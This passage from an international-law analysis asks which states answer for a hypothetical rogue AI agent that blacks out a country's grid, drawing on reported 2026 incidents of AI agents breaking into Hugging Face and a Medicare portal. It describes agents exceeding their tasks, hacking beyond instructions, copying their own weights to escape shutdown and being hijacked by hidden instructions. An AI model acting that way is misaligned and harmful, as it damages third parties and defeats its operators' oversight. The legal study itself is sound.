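Writing about Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak see the order as evidence that a single government can suddenly change who has access to the AI models that matter most for cybersecurity. Anthropic had already kept an earlier model, Mythos Preview, off the market because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. The company offered it only to selected defenders, and in June it added 150 organisations in fifteen countries. An ally that builds its defences around such a model has to trust the company to keep providing access and Washington not to interfere.

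If an agent built on an American model were attacking systems around the world, suspending foreign access to the model would be a natural first move for US officials, because they could not be sure how the agent was getting its computing power. But C's defenders might be using the same model to read through their attack logs, and they would lose it while the attack was still under way.

Hugging Face's trouble with safety filters in July was a mild version of this. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," Delangue told the Security Council, though the company had to use a Chinese model to do it. An allied government could keep an open-weight model ready and also ask Washington now for a written exception for foreign cyber agencies, which would be much easier to negotiate before a crisis than during one.

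But the June order is also encouraging for C, because it shows that Washington can get an American developer to turn off a model for every customer in the world almost at once. If the agent were using the developer's ordinary commercial service, C could hardly find a better way to shut it off than a similar order.

The order could not have prevented the attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. It kept foreign customers from using one company's models, but the agents in both attacks were running inside a different company, OpenAI. The Medicare break-in, which reached an allied government's server, happened a week after the order took effect, while it was still in force. Cutting off customers also would not stop an agent that had copied the weights to its own machines, as the agent in the example has.

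### Talking to China

China is outside most of these channels, including the network of institutes and the Budapest Convention. But Chinese companies make some of the most capable open-weight models and the country has many data centres, so China could be any of the three states in the example.

Official contact between Washington and Beijing about AI has been limited. The two governments held their first formal talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step created a channel for urgent warnings. The two sides may have added channels during 2026, and governments do not announce every one they open. A dialogue helps in a crisis only if it produces named officials who can be reached at any hour and already know what a rogue agent is. Every group in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise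 wanted such a channel.

Older channels for general emergencies between the United States and China have tended to fail when relations were bad. The two defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked for a call and his Chinese counterpart declined. Six months earlier, China had cancelled several military dialogues in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. A 2015 agreement on cybercrime also provided for a hotline, but the high-level talks that went with it faded after 2017. Beijing has often cut off contact when displeased, whereas Washington sees contact as a safety measure. A channel for AI incidents would need to keep working despite that difference, perhaps by connecting technical agencies, which attract less attention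 than defence ministers.

The argument for having such an arrangement anyway is that rivals have more to fear from each other's mistakes than allies do. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They kept competing and spying on each other, but both preferred admitting an embarrassing incident to risking a misunderstanding.

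However, notice has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the message never reached the radar crews.

"Sharing information with China" could mean several things, and they carry very different risks:

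| What C or its allies could share | What it would help China do | What it would give away |
|---|---|---|
| That an agent is loose and that nobody seems to have ordered the attack | Avoid mistaking the attack, or the response to it, for a hostile move | Little except embarrassment |
| The addresses and stolen passwords the agent is using | Block the agent and look for copies | Some idea of what C can see on other people's networks |
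| The flaw the agent exploits | Repair its own systems | A way into every system that C and its allies have not yet repaired |
| The model's weights or complete logs | Predict the agent's next steps | An advanced model, or clues to how to build one |

The first two seem worth sharing almost at once. Whether to share the third depends on how far the attack has spread. While the agent has used a flaw only against C, keeping it secret protects everyone who hasn't yet fixed it. Once the agent is using the flaw worldwide, Chinese investigators can probably recover it from their own logs, and secrecy mainly slows repairs. Washington seems very unlikely to hand over the fourth, having cut off even its allies' access to two models in June.

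A warning might also invite opportunism. If Beijing learns that an American ally is struggling with a rogue agent in its power grid, it could choose that week to put pressure on Taiwan or to carry out its own hacking while it is harder to notice. But much of that risk exists without a warning, because a national blackout would be on the news within minutes. Beijing could not easily find out how long repairs will take or whether military bases have lost power, and a useful warning need not include either detail.

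A different kind of opportunism is harder to avoid. Suppose that B is China, and that the agent has copied itself, including its weights, to a data centre there. Asking China to shut down the servers would reveal where to find a working copy of an American company's best model. China could switch the agent off, truthfully report that it had done so, and keep the weights. American officials would be tempted to say nothing and try to break into the servers themselves, which could look like an attack on China if anyone noticed. If the agent is cutting off power to cities, losing the model is the smaller harm and Washington should ask China to shut it down. Washington almost certainly wouldn't ask if the agent were only collecting health statistics.

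## When is a state responsible for an AI agent's attack?

If state A is responsible for the blackout under international law, it must end any continuing wrong and make full reparation to C, and C may gain the right to take measures against A that would otherwise be illegal. C cannot prove that A is responsible just by showing that the company is based there, or that B is responsible just by showing that the servers were there. In 2015 a UN group with American, Chinese and Russian members agreed that tracing an attack to a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

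### The two conditions

Most of the rules come from a set of articles by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply most of them as customary law, which binds states because they follow it believing that they must. CCDCOE's *State responsibility* quotes a 2024 statement in which the African Union accepts the rules on attribution for cyber operations. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), by a group of European and Chinese experts, also treats the articles as reflecting customary law.

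Under Article 2, a state commits a wrong when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. That conduct can be a failure to act. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, about mines in its waters and warned nobody. A state cannot defend itself by showing that its own law allowed what it did.

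The International Law Commission's commentary adds that a state cannot act by itself, so one or more people must have acted, or failed to act, on its behalf. There was little reason to argue about this in 2001, but it is important now because in the example no human decided to cut off C's power.

### Who acts for the state?

The answer on attribution depends on who was running the agent and why, so it helps to split the example into four versions:

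- **Private agent:** the company runs the agent for its own purposes.
- **Contractor's agent:** A's government pays the company to run the agent on a public task.
- **Military agent:** A's armed forces launch the agent to disable a criminal group's servers in B, with orders to touch nothing else. The agent finds that the group has hijacked computers at C's grid operator, and shuts those down too.
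- **Endorsed agent:** the company runs the agent for its own purposes, but A's government afterwards praises the attack or protects the company.

Five of the articles could connect these agents to A:

| Route | Private agent | Contractor's agent | Military agent | Endorsed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4: state organs | No | No | Yes | No |
| Article 5: bodies exercising public authority | No | If the law gives the company public powers | Not needed | No |
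| Article 7: acts beyond instructions | No | Only together with Article 5 | Yes, if the agent's operators broke their orders | No |
| Article 8: instruction, direction or control | No | If A instructed or controlled the operation | Not needed | No |
| Article 11: later adoption | No | If A adopts the attack as its own | Not needed | If A adopts the attack, but not if it only shields the company |

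Article 4 covers every organ of the state, whatever its function or rank, so a junior officer's conduct counts as much as a minister's. The people who launched the military agent are organs of A, but the company is not. The ICJ accepts that a body without official status can count as an organ if it depends completely on the state, but it has set a very high threshold for this. Opinio Juris' *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (2025) objects that nobody knows what "complete dependence" means and places it in "the pile of invented terms that facilitate the avoidance of international rules". An AI company with its own investors and customers would not meet the test under any reading of the phrase.

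One real incident from 2026 does fall under Article 4. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and its staff ran the agents that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. If the attempt had seriously harmed another country, Britain would have struggled to argue that the conduct was not its own.

Under Article 7, an organ's conduct remains the state's even if the organ exceeds its authority or ignores its instructions, as long as it was acting in its official capacity. In 1929 a tribunal held Mexico responsible after two of its officers shot a Frenchman who had refused to give them money, because they had used their military position to do it. Without this rule, a government could avoid responsibility for its soldiers' conduct by formally prohibiting it.

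Article 5 extends the same treatment to bodies that are not organs but that the law empowers to exercise public authority, such as a private security firm that guards prisoners. If a statute lets the contractor use its agent to police A's borders, and the agent breaks into C's systems while doing so, the break-in is attributable to A even though A forbade it. But a public contract alone is not enough. The agent in the Medicare breach was researching public spending on medicines. Even if the US government had commissioned that research from OpenAI, Article 5 probably would not have applied, because any university could do the same research.

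### Effective control

Article 8 covers people acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák, who has studied how the article applies to cyber operations, reads instructions, direction and control as three separate standards, so a state that instructs an outsider to attack is responsible even if it has no further control over how the attack proceeds. All three are hard to prove, and the ICJ's two leading judgments show how strict the standard for "control" is.

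During the 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. In its 1986 judgment the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped them, and had helped to select targets and plan operations. It still declined to attribute the contras' abuses of civilians to the United States. That would have required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The court held the United States responsible only for its own acts, which included arming the contras and laying mines near Nicaraguan ports.

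The ICJ applied the test again in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica genocide of 1995. Serbia had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army, but the court was not satisfied that Serbia had instructed or effectively controlled the massacre itself. The court rejected the looser "overall control" test used by the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. That test is met if a state finances and equips an organised armed group and helps plan its general activities. According to *The Standard of State Control in Attributing the Conduct of Non-State Actors* (Rezaei and Fazaeli, 2025), the tribunal that settles claims between Iran and the United States has also required effective control.

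If supplying an army was not enough to establish effective control, then subsidising an AI company, licensing its models or selling it cheap electricity certainly isn't. The power to switch off its models isn't enough either. In June 2026 the US government got Anthropic to suspend two models within hours, which shows how much influence a home state can have over a company. But the test requires control over a particular operation, and nobody in the government was directing what those models did for their users. The test is even harder to meet for a rogue agent, because by definition the people who run it did not want it to do what it did.

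It is less clear whether A is responsible for the attack by the contractor's agent. According to the official commentary on Article 8, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. A would rely on this passage. C would rely on another, which says that when outsiders go beyond their instructions, it also matters whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Breaking into a server to fetch the requested figures looks rather incidental, because the agent is still doing its job, though by forbidden means. A seems to have the better argument if the task was harmless. C's argument would be much stronger if A had hired the company to hack somebody and the agent hacked C as well.

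### Adopting an attack afterwards

Under Article 11 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001, reproduced by LexMea), conduct that was not originally a state's becomes its own "if and to the extent that" the state acknowledges and adopts it. The model is the Tehran hostage crisis. The ICJ did not treat the militants' seizure of the US embassy in November 1979 as Iran's act, though it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The militants' conduct became Iran's own once Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it.

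If a minister in A called the blackout a fitting lesson for C, A would probably not have adopted the attack, since under the official commentary mere approval is not adoption. But if A's government announced that the agent would keep C's grid switched off until C made some concession, and let the agent continue, the situation would look much like the Tehran case.

A does not make the attack its own by shielding the company, whether it refuses to hand over the logs, blocks an investigation or insists that the agent did nothing wrong. Such conduct could, however, breach a separate duty to cooperate or to prevent harm. An ally in A's position is much more likely to shield its company than to boast about the attack, so Article 11 will rarely help C in the cases it is most likely to face.

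### When a military agent exceeds its orders

International lawyers have studied military agents more than any other kind, usually with autonomous weapons in mind. They agree more than talk of a "responsibility gap" suggests, though they give different reasons.

The simplest position is that an AI agent is a tool, and the state that uses it is responsible for what it does. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) illustrates this with Stuxnet, a malicious program reportedly built by the United States and Israel that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The plant was cut off from outside networks, so Stuxnet had to work without live human control, but it followed rules its makers had written in advance. Haataja then imagines an "AI Stuxnet" that receives only a goal and works out its own methods. If it caused serious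 damage in a third country by mistake, the state that launched it would still be responsible.

In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) gives the legal reasoning for this view. She argues that attribution is a legal operation that depends on whether someone was performing a function of the state, not on a chain of physical causes. If soldiers deploy a weapon for military purposes, the attack is the state's, even if they could not have predicted the target. On this reasoning, A's military agent went astray as a missile might, and did not disobey in any sense that matters for attribution.

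Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, sees a possible gap. She argues that state responsibility requires human conduct that helped to cause the breach, and she finds such conduct for most systems. If an air defence system fires automatically, for example, the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy it, because the operator has almost no time to intervene. But she considers that a future system might become so independent that its link to any human decision was too weak to meet this requirement. One solution would be to treat the system itself as acting under the state's direction or control under Article 8, and to apply Article 7 if it disobeyed instructions.

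Boutin is uneasy about this solution because it suggests that machines have a will of their own, and she concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility for military AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) cites a few earlier writers who held that states could not be held responsible for fully autonomous machines without direct and effective control over them.

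Gaeta replies persuasively that if the decision to deploy is a sufficient link for an automatic air defence system, it should also be sufficient for a more intelligent one. She also points out that Article 7 applies only to organs and bodies with public authority, so it cannot support an attribution made under Article 8. The proposed solution therefore fails where A's victims would need it most, since an agent that has escaped its operators' control is unlikely to satisfy a rule that depends on instructions, direction or control.

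Pacholska agrees that existing law covers the military agent, through the commander who chose to use it. She worries that this blames a commander who may have used a properly tested system under the conditions it was tested for. For fully autonomous weapons, if they ever exist, she suggests treating the system as an agent of the state, much like a state organ. She draws on a 1949 opinion in which the ICJ defined an agent of the UN as "any person through whom it acts", though software is not a person in the ordinary sense. She presents the idea as a proposal, not current law, and denies that it would make the machine itself accountable.

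None of this changes the outcome in the example as described. A's forces launched a cyberattack and the agent attacked more than they wanted, but A is the author of the attack under both the tool position and the organ position. Boutin's test also supports this conclusion, since the decision to launch an attack agent near hijacked computers is closely connected to what followed.

The positions lead to different answers if the military agent was never meant to attack anything. Suppose a clerk in A's defence ministry asks an agent to compare the prices of spare parts, and the agent breaks into C's grid operator to find them, causing a blackout. Unlike the soldier in Gaeta's weapons cases, the clerk did not launch an attack. Under the organ position, A is still clearly responsible, because the agent was on official business, even though it exceeded its instructions. The gap position is strongest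 here, because asking for prices is a very remote cause of a blackout.

The tool position still seems right, because Gaeta's reasoning depends on the official function, not on whether the task is violent. The alternative would also let a ministry reduce its responsibility by giving its agents vaguer instructions and supervising them less.

Hijacking is a better objection to the tool position. If a thief steals a soldier's rifle, the thief's shots are not normally the state's act, and the same could be true if an outsider took over A's agent with hidden instructions. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that known methods of manipulating AI are foreseeable, so only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented one might break the link between the state and the harm. This is sensible as a standard of care, but it blurs negligence with responsibility for the attack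 itself. A may have been negligent in leaving its agent open to hijacking even if the hijacker's attack was not A's act.

State A could also plead force majeure under Article 23, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to comply. Gaeta doubts that a state could easily meet these conditions. A state that took on the risk cannot use the plea. After the summer of 2026, a government could also hardly argue that an agent attacking the wrong computers was unforeseen.

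### Which obligation would the attack break?

Besides attribution, state responsibility requires that A breached an obligation it owed to C. Three candidate obligations matter most for a cyberattack in peacetime.

A cyberattack is most naturally treated as a violation of sovereignty, a state's supreme authority over its territory. According to Haataja, a growing number of states, including France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, regard sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break, but they disagree about how serious the effects must be. France appears to count any unauthorised entry into its systems, while New Zealand does not count every intrusion. Most of these states would agree that an operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or undermines government functions. Britain instead treats sovereignty as a principle behind other rules, not as a rule that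 can itself be violated.

This disagreement matters more for something like the Medicare breach than for a blackout. Suppose an American government agency, rather than OpenAI, had run that agent. On the French view, reading files on an Australian government server would have violated sovereignty. On New Zealand's view, it might not have, because the agent did so little. On the British view, it would not have violated sovereignty at all.

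The rule of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another over matters that the other may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The military agent's attack did not break this rule, because A was not trying to make C do anything. Haataja similarly argues that the Stuxnet attack on Natanz was an intervention in Iran, but that accidental damage to enrichment plants in other countries would not have been an intervention in those countries. Intervention depends on the state's purpose in using the software, not on every technical effect. If A had launched the agent to coerce C and the agent had caused a blackout instead of the bank failure A intended, A would still have intervened.

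The ban on the use of force, in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, applies to cyberattacks whose scale and effects resemble those of conventional weapons. Deaths or wrecked equipment would probably qualify. A few hours without electricity, with no lasting damage, might not. (Whether C could use force in reply depends on a further test, that of an armed attack.)

These differences create a separate gap. On the British view, if the blackout was unintended and too mild to count as force, it broke none of the three rules, even if the agent belonged to A's army. The gap is in the obligations rather than in attribution, and it exists however autonomous the agent was. A treaty between A and C might close it.

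### Must the state have meant it?

The law of state responsibility has no general requirement of intent or fault. The International Law Commission left the matter to each obligation, which may require intent, negligence or neither. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, but Haataja finds that a state can violate sovereignty or the ban on the use of force unintentionally, even through a programming error. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding study of cyber operations, takes the same view of sovereignty.

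Under the laws of war, a state's responsibility can depend on how an obligation is worded. Pacholska imagines a base whose automated defences misidentify fleeing villagers with machetes as attackers. In one version, sentries wrongly confirm the threat and a commander approves the shooting. If the commander took every feasible precaution, she thinks it defensible to say that this honest mistake broke no rule, because the ban on attacking civilians seems to require intent. In the other version, the system fires without human confirmation. That is a breach because nobody did what was feasible to verify the target, and it is attributable to the state because a commander chose to use such a system.

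Marques proposes a standard between requiring intent and looking only at effects, under which a state is responsible for consequences that were reasonably foreseeable when it deployed the system. Unlike Haataja's approach, this would not hold a state responsible if its well-tested agent did something nobody could have expected. But whether an event was foreseeable can depend on how specifically one describes it. Hardly anyone could have predicted that the military agent would shut down those particular computers in C, but it is quite predictable that an agent told to disable a criminal network might also disable innocent victims' machines.

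Governments have dealt with accidental weapon launches before. In March 2022 an Indian missile flew into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. India blamed an accident during maintenance, expressed regret and later dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan protested at the violation of its airspace and asked for a joint investigation. India did not deny responsibility for the missile, and Pakistan did not respond with force. An attack by A's military agent might well lead to a similar exchange, provided C believed A's explanation.

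### The private company's agent

The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal belonged to OpenAI, which was running them for its own research. On the public facts, neither attack is attributable to the United States. OpenAI is not an organ of the US government, no known law gave it public authority for this work, no official is known to have instructed or controlled the agents, and the government has not adopted their actions as its own. The same is true of the incidents involving Anthropic and Meta.

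The debate about military AI does not change this result. Under the tool position, the user is responsible for the agent, but the user here is a company. Under the organ position, a state is responsible for the autonomous systems it fields, but no state fielded these. C would face the same obstacle if a human employee of the company had cut C's power for personal reasons. States are not generally responsible for what private people do, and it would be odd to make an exception for what private people's software does.

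This gives governments an incentive to leave risky agents to friendly companies, because a state answers for an agent's mistakes if it runs the agent itself but not if a company does. Governments are also growing closer to their AI companies, which may make it harder to tell state and company conduct apart. C's lawyers should therefore examine contracts, statutory powers and who set the task. If C could prove a secret request from A's intelligence service, a case that would otherwise fail under Article 2 could fall under Article 8.

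Without evidence of that kind, C has to base its claim on what A's own officials did or failed to do. The ICJ, for example, did not attribute the Srebrenica genocide to Serbia, but it held Serbia responsible for failing to try to prevent it. The duty to prevent genocide came from the Genocide Convention, so C would need to find a comparable duty to prevent cyberattacks.

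## Must a state prevent and stop attacks by AI agents from its territory?

Such a duty would most likely come from due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to keep its territory from becoming a source of harm to other states. A state that fails to do so commits a wrong of its own, so C could bring a claim against A or B without showing that either was behind the attack. But governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace, and much of the law on it assumes that someone meant to do wrong.

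### The Corfu Channel and the Trail smelter

The best-known statement of the duty is in the International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and crew members died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. It barely argued that Albania had, since Albania had no navy, and the court found the evidence that two Yugoslav ships had laid them too weak for so grave a charge.

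The court still ruled against Albania, holding that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The court would not presume that Albania knew about the mines merely because it controlled the waters. But a victim can rarely collect evidence inside another country, so the judges let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, as long as it left no room for reasonable doubt.

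There was plenty of evidence that Albania knew about the mines. It had watched the channel closely enough to fire at passing ships. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, within about 500 metres of the coast. When the court's experts sent a blacked-out boat past a lookout post on a moonless night, observers saw and heard it. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines. An Albanian lookout had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, but nobody warned the ships.

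The other founding case involved unintended harm. Fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, crossed the border and damaged land in Washington state. In 1938 an arbitral tribunal set compensation of $78,000 for the damage since 1932, according to InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental law. In 1941 the tribunal added that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. It held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and imposed controls on how the smelter could operate.

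Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *Cyber Due Diligence*, criticize writers on cyberattacks for often merging two rules from these cases. The Corfu Channel rule concerns acts contrary to other states' rights. The no-harm rule, which goes back to the Trail award, concerns significant cross-border damage, even when a lawful activity causes it.

### Which governments accept the duty in cyberspace?

In 2015 a group of UN experts agreed on a voluntary, non-binding norm that states should not knowingly let anyone commit internationally wrongful acts from their territory by digital means. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual* (2017) treats the duty as existing law. Its Rule 6 requires due diligence against cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them, and Rule 7 requires a state to take all feasible measures to end such operations. According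 to *The due diligence doctrine under Tallinn Manual 2.0*, one of the manual's editors acknowledged that some states "pushed back".

CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page maintained by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre that sponsored the manual, collects official statements from 2019 to 2024:

| Position | Governments |
|---|---|
| The duty is binding | Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and the African Union |
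| Probably binding, in softer words | Australia, which says that a state "should take reasonable steps" |
| Undecided | Canada, which is still studying the question, and Singapore, which wants more clarity |
| Not binding, or not yet | Britain, Israel, New Zealand and the United States |

Some of these governments may have changed their positions since. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and legal conviction needed for a general duty, but it also said that a state notified of harmful activity on its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it. If A were the United States, C could cite the second statement against it.

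The split matters because the home states in the real incidents have been among those that doubt the duty. The companies whose agents are known to have broken into other people's systems (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) are all American, and the one government body, AISI, is British. The United States could also argue that, even if the duty has become customary law elsewhere, it does not bind a state that objected consistently while the custom was forming.

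Britain reasons that states would not have called the norm non-binding if they believed the law already required it. Coco and de Souza Dias reply that existing international law covers new technology unless states agree otherwise, so the Corfu Channel rule needs no special version for computers. Their argument is better in principle, since Albania's duty hardly depended on the technology of the mines. C would still struggle to enforce a duty against a government that denies having one.

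Israel objects on more practical grounds that due diligence developed largely in environmental law, where the state can usually oversee the source of the harm, such as a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. This is a fair description of B, whose data centres run thousands of strangers' programs, but it fits A much less well. Only a few companies train the most capable models, mostly in huge data centres that A could inspect much as it inspects power plants.

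### What must a state know and do?

B can be in breach only if it knew, or should have known, that the agent was on its servers. Lawyers call the second case constructive knowledge. Most governments that accept the duty include constructive knowledge, but New Zealand says that any binding duty should require actual knowledge. Norway suggests that a state is more likely to be at fault for missing publicly known malware than for missing something sophisticated and new. On that test, B would often have an excuse at first, because agents improvise their tools.

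Governments on both sides of the debate agree that a state need not monitor everything on its networks. If C sends B the addresses of the servers, B's legal position therefore changes, because B can no longer say it had no reason to look.

B's obligations then depend on its capacity. Canada would not expect a state with limited technical means to respond to an attack it failed to detect, but would expect a response once the state is aware. Coco and de Souza Dias add that every state must meet a minimum, including a working cybercrime law and the basic institutions needed to act on a warning. Otherwise a government could avoid the duty by not building the capacity to fulfil it.

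Most governments also require serious harm. Denmark excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions, while the Netherlands says the harm need not be physical. A national blackout would qualify under any of these views, and the Medicare breach probably would not. Coco and de Souza Dias point out that the Corfu Channel judgment contains no such threshold and think the Tallinn experts borrowed it from the no-harm rule. The dispute makes little practical difference to C, because many trivial intrusions violate no right anyway.

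The duty is one of conduct, not of result. If B makes a proper effort and the agent escapes to a fourth country, B has complied. Governments differ on the details of a proper effort:

- Austria says that a state must at the very least inform the victim.
- Switzerland adds help with intercepting and tracing the attack.
- Italy thinks a state should share relevant information but sees no general obligation to do so.

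They also differ on when the duty begins. The Tallinn experts limited it to attacks that are under way or about to start. Ireland would also require states to act against an identifiable risk, but it has in mind people who intend to carry out a harmful operation, and nobody intended to black out C.

### Does the duty cover an accident?

In many official statements, states seem to assume that an attack has a culprit. Canada and New Zealand refer to "malicious" cyber activity, and Japan's main example is a person or group that a state supports. The UN norm concerns internationally wrongful acts, which normally only states can commit. If C has to identify a wrongdoer behind the attack, its claim could fail, because the company did not want the attack and the agent is not a legal person.

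The Tallinn experts dealt with part of this problem by asking whether the conduct would have been unlawful if the host state had done it. If B's own cyber agency had cut C's power, even by mistake, most governments that treat sovereignty as a rule would call that a violation, because the answer depends on what happened to C and not on intent. The Dutch statement also covers the use of networks on a state's territory as well as activities by people there, and says that the victim may ask for a server to be shut down whether or not a state was responsible. Coco and de Souza Dias describe due diligence as covering harms "regardless of who or what caused them".

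The facts of the Corfu Channel case also partly help C. A moored mine explodes when a ship touches it, without anyone deciding at that moment to sink the ship. Albania was at fault for saying nothing about a danger it knew of. But somebody had laid those mines on purpose, so the court did not have to consider harm that nobody wanted.

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* argues that international law "arguably" requires states to take care over the agents they allow companies to develop and deploy, and that this duty covers harm from malfunctions. It also acknowledges that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm. "Arguably" seems the right word, since few governments have said anything about accidents.

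The objection is much weaker once C has warned B. B's officials then know that computers on their territory are keeping C's hospitals without power. If they leave those computers running, they are knowingly allowing the use of their territory, and that is a human decision however the attack began. The objection is much stronger for the period before anyone knew, which is the period that matters most in a claim against A.

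### The no-harm rule and the 2001 articles

If A failed to regulate the company, C would do better to rely on the no-harm rule. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) give the fullest account of this rule and are separate from the Commission's articles on state responsibility of the same year. The draft articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad, so they can apply without an attacker or a wrongful act. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. The risk can be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disaster.

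Under these articles, a state must identify dangerous activities and require permits for them, based on a risk assessment. It must also prepare emergency plans and, if something goes wrong, notify the states in danger without delay. It does not have to run the activities itself or guarantee that no harm will occur.

The Commission cites a case like A's, in which a private company had an accident and the victims were abroad. In 1986 a fire at a warehouse of the Swiss chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine, and the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry adequately.

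The Commission also draws on the dispute over the *Alabama*, a warship built in Britain for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected in 1872 that this overlooked a neutral state's duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient. State A would therefore have a poor defence if it argued that its law gave officials no power over AI tests.

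The main difficulty is that the articles cover only harm through "physical consequences". The Commission explains that the activity itself must have a physical quality and that the harm must result from that quality, as when stored explosives blow up. On a strict reading, the articles do not apply to C's blackout, because its physical effects came from commands that the agent sent, not from any physical property of the company's computers.

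Coco and de Souza Dias answer that the Commission added this limit only to keep its subject manageable, and that the customary rule behind the articles is wider. Costa Rica has officially taken the same position and includes non-physical harm caused through digital technology. Norway applies due diligence to all hazardous activities, including cyber operations. Few other governments have gone as far. The ICJ has applied the no-harm rule in environmental disputes.

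The articles are also not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, writes that the UN General Assembly "took note" of them, and the Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists no treaty based on them. C would have a plausible claim against A, but nobody has tested a claim like it.

### What did states A and B owe?

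If C's lawyers take the broader view of both rules, the two states' duties look like this:

| | State A, where the company is based | State B, where the servers are |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Find out which AI work could cause serious harm abroad, license it and plan for an escape | Have a cybercrime law and a cyber agency that can act on warnings |
| During the attack | Warn C, make the company stop the agent and share what responders need | Once it knows, take reasonable steps to stop the agent and tell C what it finds |
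| Afterwards | Investigate, repair its regulation and pay for harm that its own breach caused | Investigate and pay for harm that its own delay caused |

The duties in the top left cell are the most disputed, because they depend on extending the no-harm rule to software.

Suppose A licensed the company. If officials assessed the risk carefully and the agent then did something that no informed expert could have expected, A is not in breach. If they approved the work without asking how the company would contain its agents, the licence would weaken A's case, because it would prove that A knew about the activity. Having no licensing system would not excuse A, since the Commission's version of the duty includes looking for dangerous activities. The use of B's servers would not excuse A either, because the Commission expects each state with jurisdiction over an activity to comply.

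During the attack, A may want to protect the company's trade secrets or its own intelligence. The 2001 articles allow a state to withhold such information, but it must cooperate in good faith and provide as much as it can. The agent's known methods and the addresses it uses could help C's engineers a great deal, even if they never see the model's weights.

Shutting down the machines that run the agent could harm B's own residents, for example if those machines also hold a hospital's records. The official statements do not explain how to weigh that harm. If B has to act reasonably, it should presumably compare it with the harm to C, and a national blackout in C outweighs a lot of lost business in B. If patients were at risk, B could fairly take an hour to move the hospital's records first, or could block the agent's traffic to C's grid in the meantime.

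The cost of a shutdown would not excuse B from giving a warning. In the Corfu Channel case, the court accepted that Albania might not have had time to notify all shipping if the mines had been laid the night before. It still held Albania responsible because Albania could have warned the approaching ships. B must likewise take quick, inexpensive steps while it decides what else to do.

After the attack, C can demand an explanation, and under the 1949 judgment neither state can simply reply that it knows nothing. The court also counted Albania's failure to investigate as evidence that it had known about the mines. A government that refuses to investigate an attack may therefore strengthen the case against itself.

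C might still recover little money. If B learned of the agent at noon and could have stopped it by one o'clock, B should not have to pay for the damage done that morning. A claim against A would be harder, because C would have to show that better regulation would have stopped this agent. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the ICJ awarded no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent genocide, because nobody had shown with enough certainty that proper efforts would have averted the massacre. C would normally need a treaty to get compensation without proving a breach.

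### Did the incidents of 2026 make such an attack foreseeable?

The Commission does not hold states responsible for consequences that nobody could foresee. The test is objective and depends on what a properly informed observer would have recognised as a risk. C would argue that the incidents of 2026 made such attacks foreseeable. On July 30 the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) was already telling clients that the question was when, not whether, an agent would go rogue and hack autonomously. A Just Security article on AI cyber operations called the incidents "warning shots".

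The US government plainly knew of the risk. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that an executive order on frontier AI models was issued in June. At the end of July, President Trump said Washington was considering measures to rein in AI tools, according to a BBC report carried by Hiru News.

A would reply that these incidents made only a certain kind of harm foreseeable. None of the agents caused anything like a blackout, and the Commission says the degree of harm should also be foreseeable.

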